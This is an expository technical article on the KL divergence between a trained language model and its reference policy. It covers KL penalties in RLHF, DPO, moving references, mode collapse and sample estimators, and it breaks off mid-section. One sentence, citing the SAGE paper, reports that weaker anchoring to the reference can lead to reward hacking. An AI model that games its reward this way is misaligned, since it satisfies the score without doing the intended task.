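# KL Divergence Between an Aligned Model and Its Reference Policy: Penalties, Estimators and Second-Order Approximations

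## Policies, reference models and the KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951, and developers of language models now use it to measure how far a model has moved from the one it started as. It matters most in alignment training, which changes a model so that its responses fit what people want. This training usually works by raising a score that only approximates what people want, so a model can drift far from its starting point while its score keeps improving. Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that models that drift too far may repeat text, switch languages suddenly, or produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Most implementations therefore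 penalize the model's KL divergence from a starting point. After training, the same quantity can also measure how much alignment training changed a model, or how much later fine-tuning changed an aligned one.

### Policies and where the reference comes from

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the draw produces a special end-of-response token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the tokens before it:

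π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The subscript θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

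Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to predict those choices. The policy then writes responses, and training shifts its probability towards the kinds of response that the reward model scores highly. Where answers can be checked mechanically, as in mathematics, a verification program can replace the reward model.

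Each training stage saves a checkpoint of the model's parameters, and any checkpoint can serve as the reference policy π_ref. In RLHF it is usually the SFT checkpoint, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a run with no SFT model, in which reinforcement learning began directly from the pretrained OLMo-2-7B, an openly released model. The penalty weight was zero, so the KL was only a diagnostic. Over about a million episodes, the reward increased while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy.

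Some papers consider less common references. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the policy from the previous update among the possible references, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses several references at once. If the concern is that a customer's fine-tuning will weaken a model's safety training, the aligned checkpoint is the natural reference. A KL of 10 nats from a base model measures something different from a KL of 10 nats from an aligned model, even when the trained model is the same.

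### The definition

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Outcomes to which p gives probability zero contribute nothing to the sum.

A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough to see the definition at work. Suppose that at some point in a response the reference policy gives them probabilities π_ref = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and that training has moved the policy to π_θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Then

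KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.092 nats,

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

These numbers can be read as evidence for an observer who sees tokens and wants to know which of the two policies generated them. Token B is 1.5 times as likely under π_θ as under π_ref, so seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of π_θ by 1.5 and adds ln 1.5 to the log-odds. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the average amount that each token adds to the log-odds when π_θ generated the tokens. At 0.092 nats a token, an observer who starts at even odds needs about 33 independent draws before the expected log-odds reach ln 20, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. If the two policies were identical, no amount of text would let the observer tell them apart.

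Single terms in the sum can be negative, as the term for token A is in the first line of arithmetic. The total cannot. For any positive number r, log r ≤ r − 1, with equality only at r = 1. Putting r = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ) ≤ Σ p(y) ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 ) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

so KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 0, and it equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, reaches the same place through data compression: KL(p ‖ q) is the extra length paid for encoding data from p with a code built for q, and no code beats the one that matches the true source.

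The divergence can also be infinite. This happens if p gives positive probability to even one outcome to which q gives probability zero, because the ratio p(y)/q(y) then has a zero denominator. Language models rarely have this problem, because the softmax function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities never outputs an exact zero for finite scores, but it can arise when a sampler or filter removes tokens from the reference. Because the set of possible strings is infinite, KL can also be infinite between two models that both give every string a positive probability. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) therefore assumes that the divergence is finite.

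People in post-training teams often say "KL distance", a habit that Lambert concedes is loose, since KL is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality. The second failing matters for anyone who tracks a model through several rounds of training. Suppose that a base model answers yes to some question with probability 0.5, the aligned model with probability 0.6, and a later fine-tuned version with probability 0.7. The KL from aligned to base is about 0.020 nats and the KL from fine-tuned to aligned about 0.022, but the KL from fine-tuned to base is 0.082, roughly twice their sum. Small steps in the same direction compound, much as squared distances do. (The likeness to a squared distance becomes exact in the limit of small steps, where the Fisher information matrix supplies the geometry.)

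### The two directions

In the three-token example the two directions differ by less than a tenth, but the choice between them matters a great deal once one policy makes an outcome very rare.

| π_ref | π_θ | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| (0.7, 0.2999, 0.0001) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.352 | 0.235 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.0001, 0.1999) | 0.245 | 1.357 |

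In the middle row, the trained policy often produces a token that the reference almost never produces. The *reverse* KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), weights each log-ratio by the trained policy's probability for the token, so this token contributes 0.2 × ln 2000, or about 1.5 nats. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), weights it by the reference's probability, 0.0001, so the token contributes almost nothing. In the bottom row, the trained policy almost never produces a token that the reference produced a fifth of the time, and that token contributes much more to the forward KL than to the reverse KL. Reverse KL is thus sensitive to new behaviour, and forward KL to lost behaviour.

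Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" or "mass-covering", and reverse KL "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one of several good ways to answer a question. A policy that minimises forward KL has to leave some probability wherever the reference has any, whereas one that minimises reverse KL can settle on a single peak and ignore the rest. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, notes that the two solutions differ when the model family is not expressive enough to match the target. A model that can match the target exactly brings both divergences to zero. The difference matters in practice when the reference is only one term in a larger objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better in a mathematical reasoning experiment with the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests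 this is probably because forward KL keeps the policy's choices more spread out than is useful for mathematics.

The two directions also need samples from different models. Reverse KL is an average over π_θ, so estimating it requires responses from the model in training, while forward KL is an average over π_ref and requires responses from the reference. RLHF already generates fresh responses from π_θ, which makes reverse KL convenient there. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL because its training data was sampled once, in advance, from a fixed reference policy.

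Sources use these terms inconsistently. Amos uses forward and reverse only for the order of the arguments when one distribution is fixed and the other is being optimised, which gives the usage above. At least one tutorial on KL estimators instead calls KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) the forward KL. Lambert uses "reverse KL" in the same chapter for both KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) and the divergence of π_θ from the reward-optimal policy, which is a different quantity. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the forward direction "zero-avoiding", the standard term, but *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* calls it "zero-forcing".

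Lambert corrected one of his slides on distillation, the training of a student model π_θ to imitate a teacher π_T. The slide showed log π_T − log π_θ for a single token, which looks like a forward KL. But the token was sampled from the student, so the expression averages to −KL(π_θ ‖ π_T), the negative of the reverse KL. Writing out both arguments of the KL and stating which model the samples came from avoids this confusion.

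### From tokens to whole responses

The example so far covers a single draw, but a response is a long sequence of draws. The divergence between two policies over whole responses is a sum over infinitely many strings, which, as Amini and colleagues point out, cannot in general be computed exactly. The chain rule breaks this sum into smaller sums, each over the vocabulary.

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the log-ratio log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) is a sum of token log-ratios. Now average that sum over responses from π_θ, one position at a time. At position n, hold the prefix h_n fixed, meaning the prompt and the n − 1 tokens before this one. Averaging the token log-ratio over the next token gives exactly the KL between the two next-token distributions after h_n. What remains is to average over the prefixes that π_θ produces:

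KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_n E_{h_n ∼ π_θ} [ KL( π_θ(· | h_n) ‖ π_ref(· | h_n) ) ].

The left side is the *sequence KL* and the terms in brackets are *token KLs*. Positions after the end-of-response token add zero because both policies have stopped. The prefixes are sampled from the policy in the first argument, so for KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) the same derivation gives token KLs in the other direction, at prefixes sampled from π_ref.

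Suppose the three-token example is the first token of a two-token response. After A or B, the two policies agree completely about the second token. After C they disagree: π_θ gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and π_ref gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), a token KL of 1.456 nats in either direction. The trained policy writes C a fifth of the time, so the sequence KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is 0.092 + 0.2 × 1.456 ≈ 0.383 nats. The reference writes C only a tenth of the time, so KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is 0.085 + 0.1 × 1.456 ≈ 0.231 nats. The totals differ mainly because the trained policy writes C twice as often as the reference.

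One can also mix the two by taking token KLs of the form KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) at prefixes from the reference's responses or from a fixed collection of text. In the example, using the reference's prefixes gives 0.238 nats, which is not the sequence KL in either direction. Such mixtures are common and often sensible. In distillation, as Amos describes it, the contexts may come from a dataset or from the student's own responses, and developers choose the direction of the token KL separately. But a token KL averaged over text the trained policy didn't generate can miss disagreements at prefixes that only the policy's own responses would reach.

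### Per token, per response, per prompt

Sequence KL tends to grow with length because each token's expected contribution is never negative. A rate of 0.1 nats per token gives 20 nats over a 200-token answer and 200 nats over a 2,000-token chain of reasoning. Some authors report the total, and others divide by length in different ways. For example, if one response has 10 tokens and a KL of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a KL of 20 nats, the average per response is 12.5 nats. "Mean KL per token" can refer either to the total KL divided by the total number of tokens, which is 25/1,010 or about 0.025 nats, or to the average of the two responses' per-token rates, which is 0.26 nats, about ten times larger.

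In practice, policies respond to prompts, so each prompt has its own KL divergence. Amini and colleagues describe the usual practice of reporting the average over a collection of prompts. That average can depend mostly on which prompts are in the collection. For example, safety training might change the model's behavior by only 0.5 nats per response in ordinary conversation, but by 30 nats per response to dangerous requests. The same pair of models would then have an average KL of about 0.8 nats on a test set with one dangerous request in a hundred, and over 15 nats on a set where half the requests are dangerous.

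A published KL figure therefore depends on the direction, the reference model, the source of the prefixes, the prompts, the normalisation and the base of the logarithm. It usually also depends on an estimator, since few people compute the KL exactly. Only a change of base can be made by multiplying by a constant. Converting between per-token and per-response figures requires the response lengths, and changing the direction, the reference model or the prompts requires running the models again.

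## The KL penalty in training and the policy it produces

To use the divergence as a penalty, developers subtract it from the reward. For each prompt x, training then tries to maximize

J(π_θ) = E_{y ∼ π_θ}[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the penalty weight β is the price of one nat in units of reward. A change that raises the expected reward by 0.3 and adds 2 nats of divergence is worth making at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.2.

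### The optimal policy

If one ignores the limits on what a network can represent, a short calculation gives the best policy exactly. Multiply the reference's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( R(x, y)/β ).

Taking logarithms gives R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for R in the objective cancels the reference, leaving

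J(π_θ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π_θ, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum when π_θ = π*. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert interprets the identity to mean that penalized reinforcement learning minimizes a reverse KL to π*, the "reward-tilted reference".

Suppose that the tokens A, B and C from the earlier example are complete responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

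| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.335 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.002, 0.035, 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.105 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.303 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C only slightly more probability than A, because A is seven times as likely as C under the reference policy. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy nearly always produces C. It scores 1.434 on the penalized objective, compared with 1.424 for a policy that always produces C, because moving the remaining probability to C would increase the KL penalty more than it would increase the expected reward.

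Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*. Multiplying the rewards and β by the same number changes neither, so a value such as β = 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

The tilt applies to whole responses, so its effect on a single token depends on what tends to follow that token. At each prefix, the optimal policy weights the reference's probability for each token by the average of exp(R/β) over the reference's completions after that token. Suppose β = 0.25 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference reaches a correct answer half the time after one opening word and a tenth of the time after another, the averages are 27.8 and 6.4. The optimal policy therefore raises the odds of the first word over the second by a factor of about 4.4, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

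### From melodies to language models

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this objective to recurrent neural networks that generated melodies or strings describing molecules. They trained a network on data and froze a copy of it. They then trained another copy with rewards for following rules of music theory, or for producing molecules with useful properties, while penalizing its KL from the frozen copy. Their formula divides the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the KL by β, which yields the same optimum.

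They also compared the KL penalty with a simpler objective that adds the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. The KL penalty also includes an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices. Without that term, the best policy is deterministic. In the three-response example at β = 1, the simpler objective scores A at −0.36, B at −0.61 and C at −0.30. Its optimum always produces C, even though C scores only about 0.05 higher than A, whereas the KL-penalized optimum produces all three responses often.

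Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2, using a reward model fitted to human choices. They gave each response the reward R − β log(π_θ/π_ref), whose average is the penalized objective. They wanted the penalty to supply the entropy bonus and to keep the policy among responses that the reward model could score reliably. The penalty also defined part of the task, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

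Later RLHF systems kept the KL penalty in the reward and usually optimized it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each update so that the new policy cannot gain by moving a token's probability too far from the current policy's. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler method common in training reasoning models, scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. It moves the penalty from the reward to the loss and applies it token by token, which also changes the gradient.

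### Setting β

Ziegler and colleagues used both of the main ways to set β. For summarization they fixed it, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model's output to unit variance on the reference's samples, so a nat cost a tenth of a standard deviation of reward in the first case. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each update:

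e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ), β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12 or more, e_t is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent per update, so it takes about 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, so 10 nats came to about 0.4 nats per token.

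A third option is to maximize expected reward among policies whose KL from the reference is at most a fixed limit. The solution has the same exponential form, with β set so that the KL equals the limit. In the example, a limit of 0.335 nats gives the policy in the β = 1 row of the table, and any limit above 2.303 nats allows the policy that always produces C. In principle, a developer can therefore reach the same policies by choosing either β or the limit.

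In practice, training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward on a task with a known reward function, and their policies were still well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. When training stops before the optimum, a fixed β and a KL target can give different results, because the controller that enforces the target adjusts β to compensate for slow or unstable learning.

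*Beyond RLHF* (2025) raises a more basic problem with the choice. In ordinary statistics, a regularizer makes up for scarce data and should fade as data accumulates. Here, letting β fade to zero makes the optimal policy deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model, but keeping β positive prevents the policy from fully learning what the preferences show. The paper proposes adding an entropy term. This remedy relies on the strong assumption that people's preferences reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model, which many uses of RLHF do not need.

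### DPO and the penalty nobody computes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the logarithmic form of the optimum, R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

R(y_w) − R(y_l) = β u, where u = log( π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ).

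Under the usual reward model, people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO replaces the reward difference with βu, substitutes π_θ for π*, and trains the policy on the recorded preferences by minimizing −log σ(βu). The loss contains no KL term, but β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. If people prefer one response 88 percent of the time, the reward difference is about 2, so u must reach 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1 to match that rate.

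Given π_ref, the optimal policy for one value of β also determines the optimum for any other. Since exp(λR/β) is the λ-th power of exp(R/β), the optimum at β/λ is proportional to π_ref (π*_β/π_ref)^λ. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this rule approximately, token by token, to estimate what a slightly larger or smaller β would have produced, then adjusts β during training without training a separate model for each value.

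The derivation assumes that the data constrain the whole policy, but real preference data cover only a few responses per prompt. Suppose the dataset compares only B with C, people choose C 73 percent of the time, and β = 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when C is about 1.36 times as likely as B. The true optimum (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) meets that condition, but so does (0.976, 0.010, 0.014), which puts almost all the probability on A, a response that nobody rated. A computed KL penalty would distinguish these two policies. *Beyond RLHF* cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution, and warns that DPO can give probability to responses the reference would never select.

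Tang and colleagues, in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), used a Taylor expansion to locate the regularizer that such offline losses do contain. Expanding DPO's loss around u = 0 gives

−log σ(βu) ≈ log 2 − βu/2 + β²u²/8.

Dividing by β/2 and dropping the constant leaves −u + βu²/4. The linear term favors the preferred response, and the quadratic term penalizes movement of the log-ratio in either direction, in proportion to β.

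On average, the squared term acts exactly like a KL penalty when the two responses are independent samples from the current policy. Let ℓ(y) = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), and let s(y) be the score, the gradient of log π_θ(y) with respect to θ. The expected gradient of u²/4 is then ½ E[(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(s₁ − s₂)]. The score has mean zero under the current policy, so this equals E[ℓ s], the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

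DPO, however, usually trains on responses collected in advance. Its squared term can stay small while the policy moves probability to responses outside the dataset, as in the example with A. The approximation also fails when βu is large. If every label for a pair agrees, the quadratic formula reaches its minimum at βu = 2, but the exact loss keeps falling as u increases, so it does not stop the policy from drifting further.

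### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can become a poor guide when good responses are very different from anything it would generate. Updating the reference during training is an old idea. Jaques and colleagues point out that Ψ-learning, one of the methods they built on, penalized divergence from the previous iteration's policy.

In penalized PPO, clipping holds the policy near its current version π_t, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the starting policy π₀. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the region satisfying both demands shrinks as π_t moves away from π₀. They replace the clipping and the single penalty with two KL penalties, weighted α for π₀ and 1 − α for π_t, which are equivalent to one penalty towards a geometric mixture proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). With α = 0.5, π₀ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and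 π_t = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the mixture is about (0.605, 0.250, 0.145).

In a helpfulness test with 1,000 prompts, a language model judge preferred their two-penalty version of PPO to the starting model 88 percent of the time, against 81 percent for standard PPO. Adding the usual clipping raised the figure to 90 percent. The researchers also report higher reward at equal KL, so the gain probably does not come merely from letting the policy move further from the starting model. However, both the reward and the judge are learned models.

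If each update reached its optimum exactly, the penalty towards the current policy would slow training but not change where it ends, as long as α is above zero. Setting π_t equal to the next policy in the closed-form solution gives π proportional to π₀ exp(R/(αβ)), which is the ordinary optimum for a penalty towards π₀ with weight αβ.

The reference can also be an exponential moving average of the policy. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, after each step, the reference's parameters become η times their old value plus 1 − η times the policy's. According to the paper's analysis, the gap between policy and reference settles at a constant size under a steady reward gradient. Because the reference keeps following the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move in total. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9 percent with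 this method and 50.8 percent with GRPO. The method also improved a 3-billion-parameter model by an average of 35.6 percent over seven question-answering datasets with search. Those runs also used a new KL estimator, so the gains are not due to the moving reference alone.

Developers can also update the reference in jumps, by periodically copying the current policy into it. If each round is trained to its optimum, k rounds at weight β end at the same policy as one round at β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 in the three-response example therefore produce the β = 0.25 row of the table. The divergences within the four rounds are 0.335, 0.275, 0.105 and 0.033 nats, but the final policy is 2.105 nats from where it began. A developer who logs only the KL from the latest reference would never see a value above 0.34. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* combines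 repeated reference updates with changes to the objective and the sampling weights, in a recipe that beat the DAPO recipe by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics.

### Does the KL penalty cause mode collapse?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent symptom of this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. The model becomes more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in several attempts.

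One explanation is the direction of the KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to the mode-seeking character of reverse KL. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) adds that reverse KL confines the policy to responses that the reference can produce, and proposes forward KL instead. Strictly, reverse KL rules out only responses to which the reference assigns zero probability, and a softmax never assigns zero. The penalty for rare responses is finite. If the reference assigns an answer a probability of one in a million, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL of 13.8 nats and a penalty of 13.8β.

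GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the target π* itself. If π* is narrow, a perfect optimizer will produce a narrow policy whichever divergence describes its approach to π*. In the 2026 version, they identify two ways π* can end up narrow. First, differences in reward turn into exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.01 more than another gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in relative probability. Second, responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference, so lowering β never makes a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common correct one. If B and C both earned a reward of 1, B would remain twice as likely as C at every β.

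The optimal policy still concentrates on the best response if the penalty uses forward KL instead. Maximizing E[R] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) gives π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(ν − R(y)), where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. With the rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.25, that policy is about (0.086, 0.049, 0.865). It is less extreme than the reverse-KL optimum, which gives C a probability of 0.962, but it becomes more concentrated as β falls.

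*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, but its theorem guarantees only that every action keeps a nonzero probability if the reference gives it one. This does not rule out the collapse described above, because an action with probability 1 in 22,000 satisfies the theorem but would almost certainly not appear in ten sampled responses.

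When answers are simply right or wrong, the optimal policy π* can remain diverse even at a very small β. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which keep their relative probabilities. If the reference is right 10 percent of the time, the KL divergence of this limit from the reference is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real networks usually cannot represent this limiting policy, and that a small β then favours memorizing one correct answer.

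Suppose a network can represent two policies. The first writes varied answers, is right 95 percent of the time, and has a KL divergence of 3 nats from the reference. The second always writes the same correct answer, which the reference produces once in a billion samples, so its divergence is 20.7 nats. At β = 0.1, the varied policy scores higher on the penalized objective, 0.65 to −1.07. At β = 0.001, the penalty is so small that the single-answer policy scores higher, 0.979 to 0.947. The paper presents its conclusion as a qualitative prediction and illustrates it with a toy model, so it gives no threshold for β in a real training run.

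These accounts agree that the KL penalty is too weak or has the wrong target, not that it causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only opposes. That paper divides each reward by the policy's probability of the outcome, which makes the unpenalized optimum proportional to reward. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good responses that the reference rarely writes. In the case where B and C both earn 1, adding β ln 2 to C's reward, or 0.17 at β = 0.25, makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity with either direction of KL, whereas naive use of either direction failed.

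*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO to make it more mode-seeking rather than more diverse, on the grounds that mode-seeking divergences often perform better.

### Dropping the penalty, and practice in 2026

Many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty. *SAGE* (2026) lists several such recipes, including DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025), among attempts to reduce mode collapse by holding the policy less closely to the reference. The original argument for the penalty is also weaker when the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Ziegler and colleagues needed to keep the policy where a learned reward model was reliable, but a verifier remains valid however unusual the reasoning. A long chain of reasoning also accumulates many nats of KL, so even with a modest β the penalty can outweigh a reward of at most 1.

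*SAGE* also reports that weaker anchoring can widen the range of solutions but often destabilizes training, which may lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty where the earlier model was confident and relaxes it on uncertain "critical tokens", where exploration could change the outcome. It multiplies each token's penalty by that model's certainty, a score between 0 and 1, raised to a large power. With a power of 500, a token with certainty 0.999 keeps 61 percent of its penalty, and one with certainty 0.99 keeps less than 1 percent.

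In an arithmetic task averaged over nine random seeds, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than an ordinary penalty, though with wide error margins. Performance fell sharply at a power of 10,000, where even a token with a certainty of 0.999 receives almost no penalty. This suggests that the penalty on confident tokens had helped preserve something useful. The model in this experiment was extremely confident on most tokens, and the researchers expect the best range to differ in other settings.

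According to Lambert's 2026 account of current practice, training against a reward model generally still uses a KL penalty, but a small fixed β has largely replaced the adaptive controllers of 2019. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct codebase uses a static β of 0.05. Many reasoning recipes that rely on verifiers, however, have no KL term.

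The penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents, which act through software tools over many turns. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When he and his colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero in the final recipe.

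Developers of these agents worry more about divergence between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. The two may differ because the generation software runs slightly different numerics from the training software or uses parameters that are a few updates old. The mismatch grows over long interactions, and the TMax team saw more instability after ten agent turns and none below five. Several recent recipes therefore ignore the gradient from tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. This keeps the trained policy close to the one that generated its data, but no term in the objective holds it near the model it started from.

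Research on the older penalty still continues, including the work on moving references, and He and colleagues describe the penalty as a choice that depends on the task. On-policy training also limits divergence to some extent. Lambert cites an experiment in which, among policies that solved a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tended to find those closest in KL to the starting model. A run with β = 0 may therefore end near its reference or far from it, so the divergence must be measured to know which.

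## Estimating the divergence and its gradient from samples

The exact sequence KL is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows about 10^102 responses of 20 tokens. Training software therefore estimates the KL, both for logging and for the penalty, by drawing responses from π_θ, computing an estimate from each, and averaging the estimates.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over infinitely many samples equals the true value, and its standard deviation measures how far a single estimate typically falls from that average. The estimators that take the least computation use only the probabilities that π_θ and π_ref give each sampled token. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three of them, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3.

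### Three estimators from a single sample

Let y be an outcome sampled from π_θ, and let ρ = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y). The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over π_θ, so the log-ratio of a single sample is already an unbiased estimate:

k1 = −log ρ.

The average log-ratio over samples is a noisy estimate of the KL. When the policies are close, the log-ratio is negative nearly as often as it is positive, so most of the values cancel and the KL is the small remainder.

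Schulman had often used a different formula in his own code:

k2 = ½ (log ρ)².

It is never negative and has much lower variance. It is biased, but the bias is small near the reference, where its expected value and the KL have the same second-order expansion.

To remove the bias and keep the scatter low, Schulman adds a control variate to k1. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that cancels part of an estimator's noise. The average of ρ over π_θ is Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1, as long as π_θ gives some probability to everything that π_ref does. So ρ − 1 averages to zero, and −log ρ + λ(ρ − 1) is unbiased for every λ. The two parts move in opposite directions, since a large ρ makes −log ρ low and ρ − 1 high. The λ with the least variance depends on both policies and is hard to calculate, so Schulman sets λ = 1:

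k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Because log ρ ≤ ρ − 1, the inequality that makes the KL itself non-negative, k3 is never negative for any sample.

For the three-token example, with π_θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the estimators take these values:

| | A | B | C | Average under π_θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1.400 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.404 |
| k1 | −0.336 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.092 | 0.440 |
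| k2 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.193 | 0.092 | 0.051 |

The true KL is 0.092 nats. k2 overestimates it by about 10 percent, while k1 and k3 are right on average. The standard deviation of k1 is nearly five times the true KL, and about 75 samples of k1 are needed to match the precision of one sample of k3. The best λ here is 1.08, so λ = 1 is close to optimal.

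Schulman ran the same comparison on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means. Bias and standard deviation appear here as multiples of the true KL:

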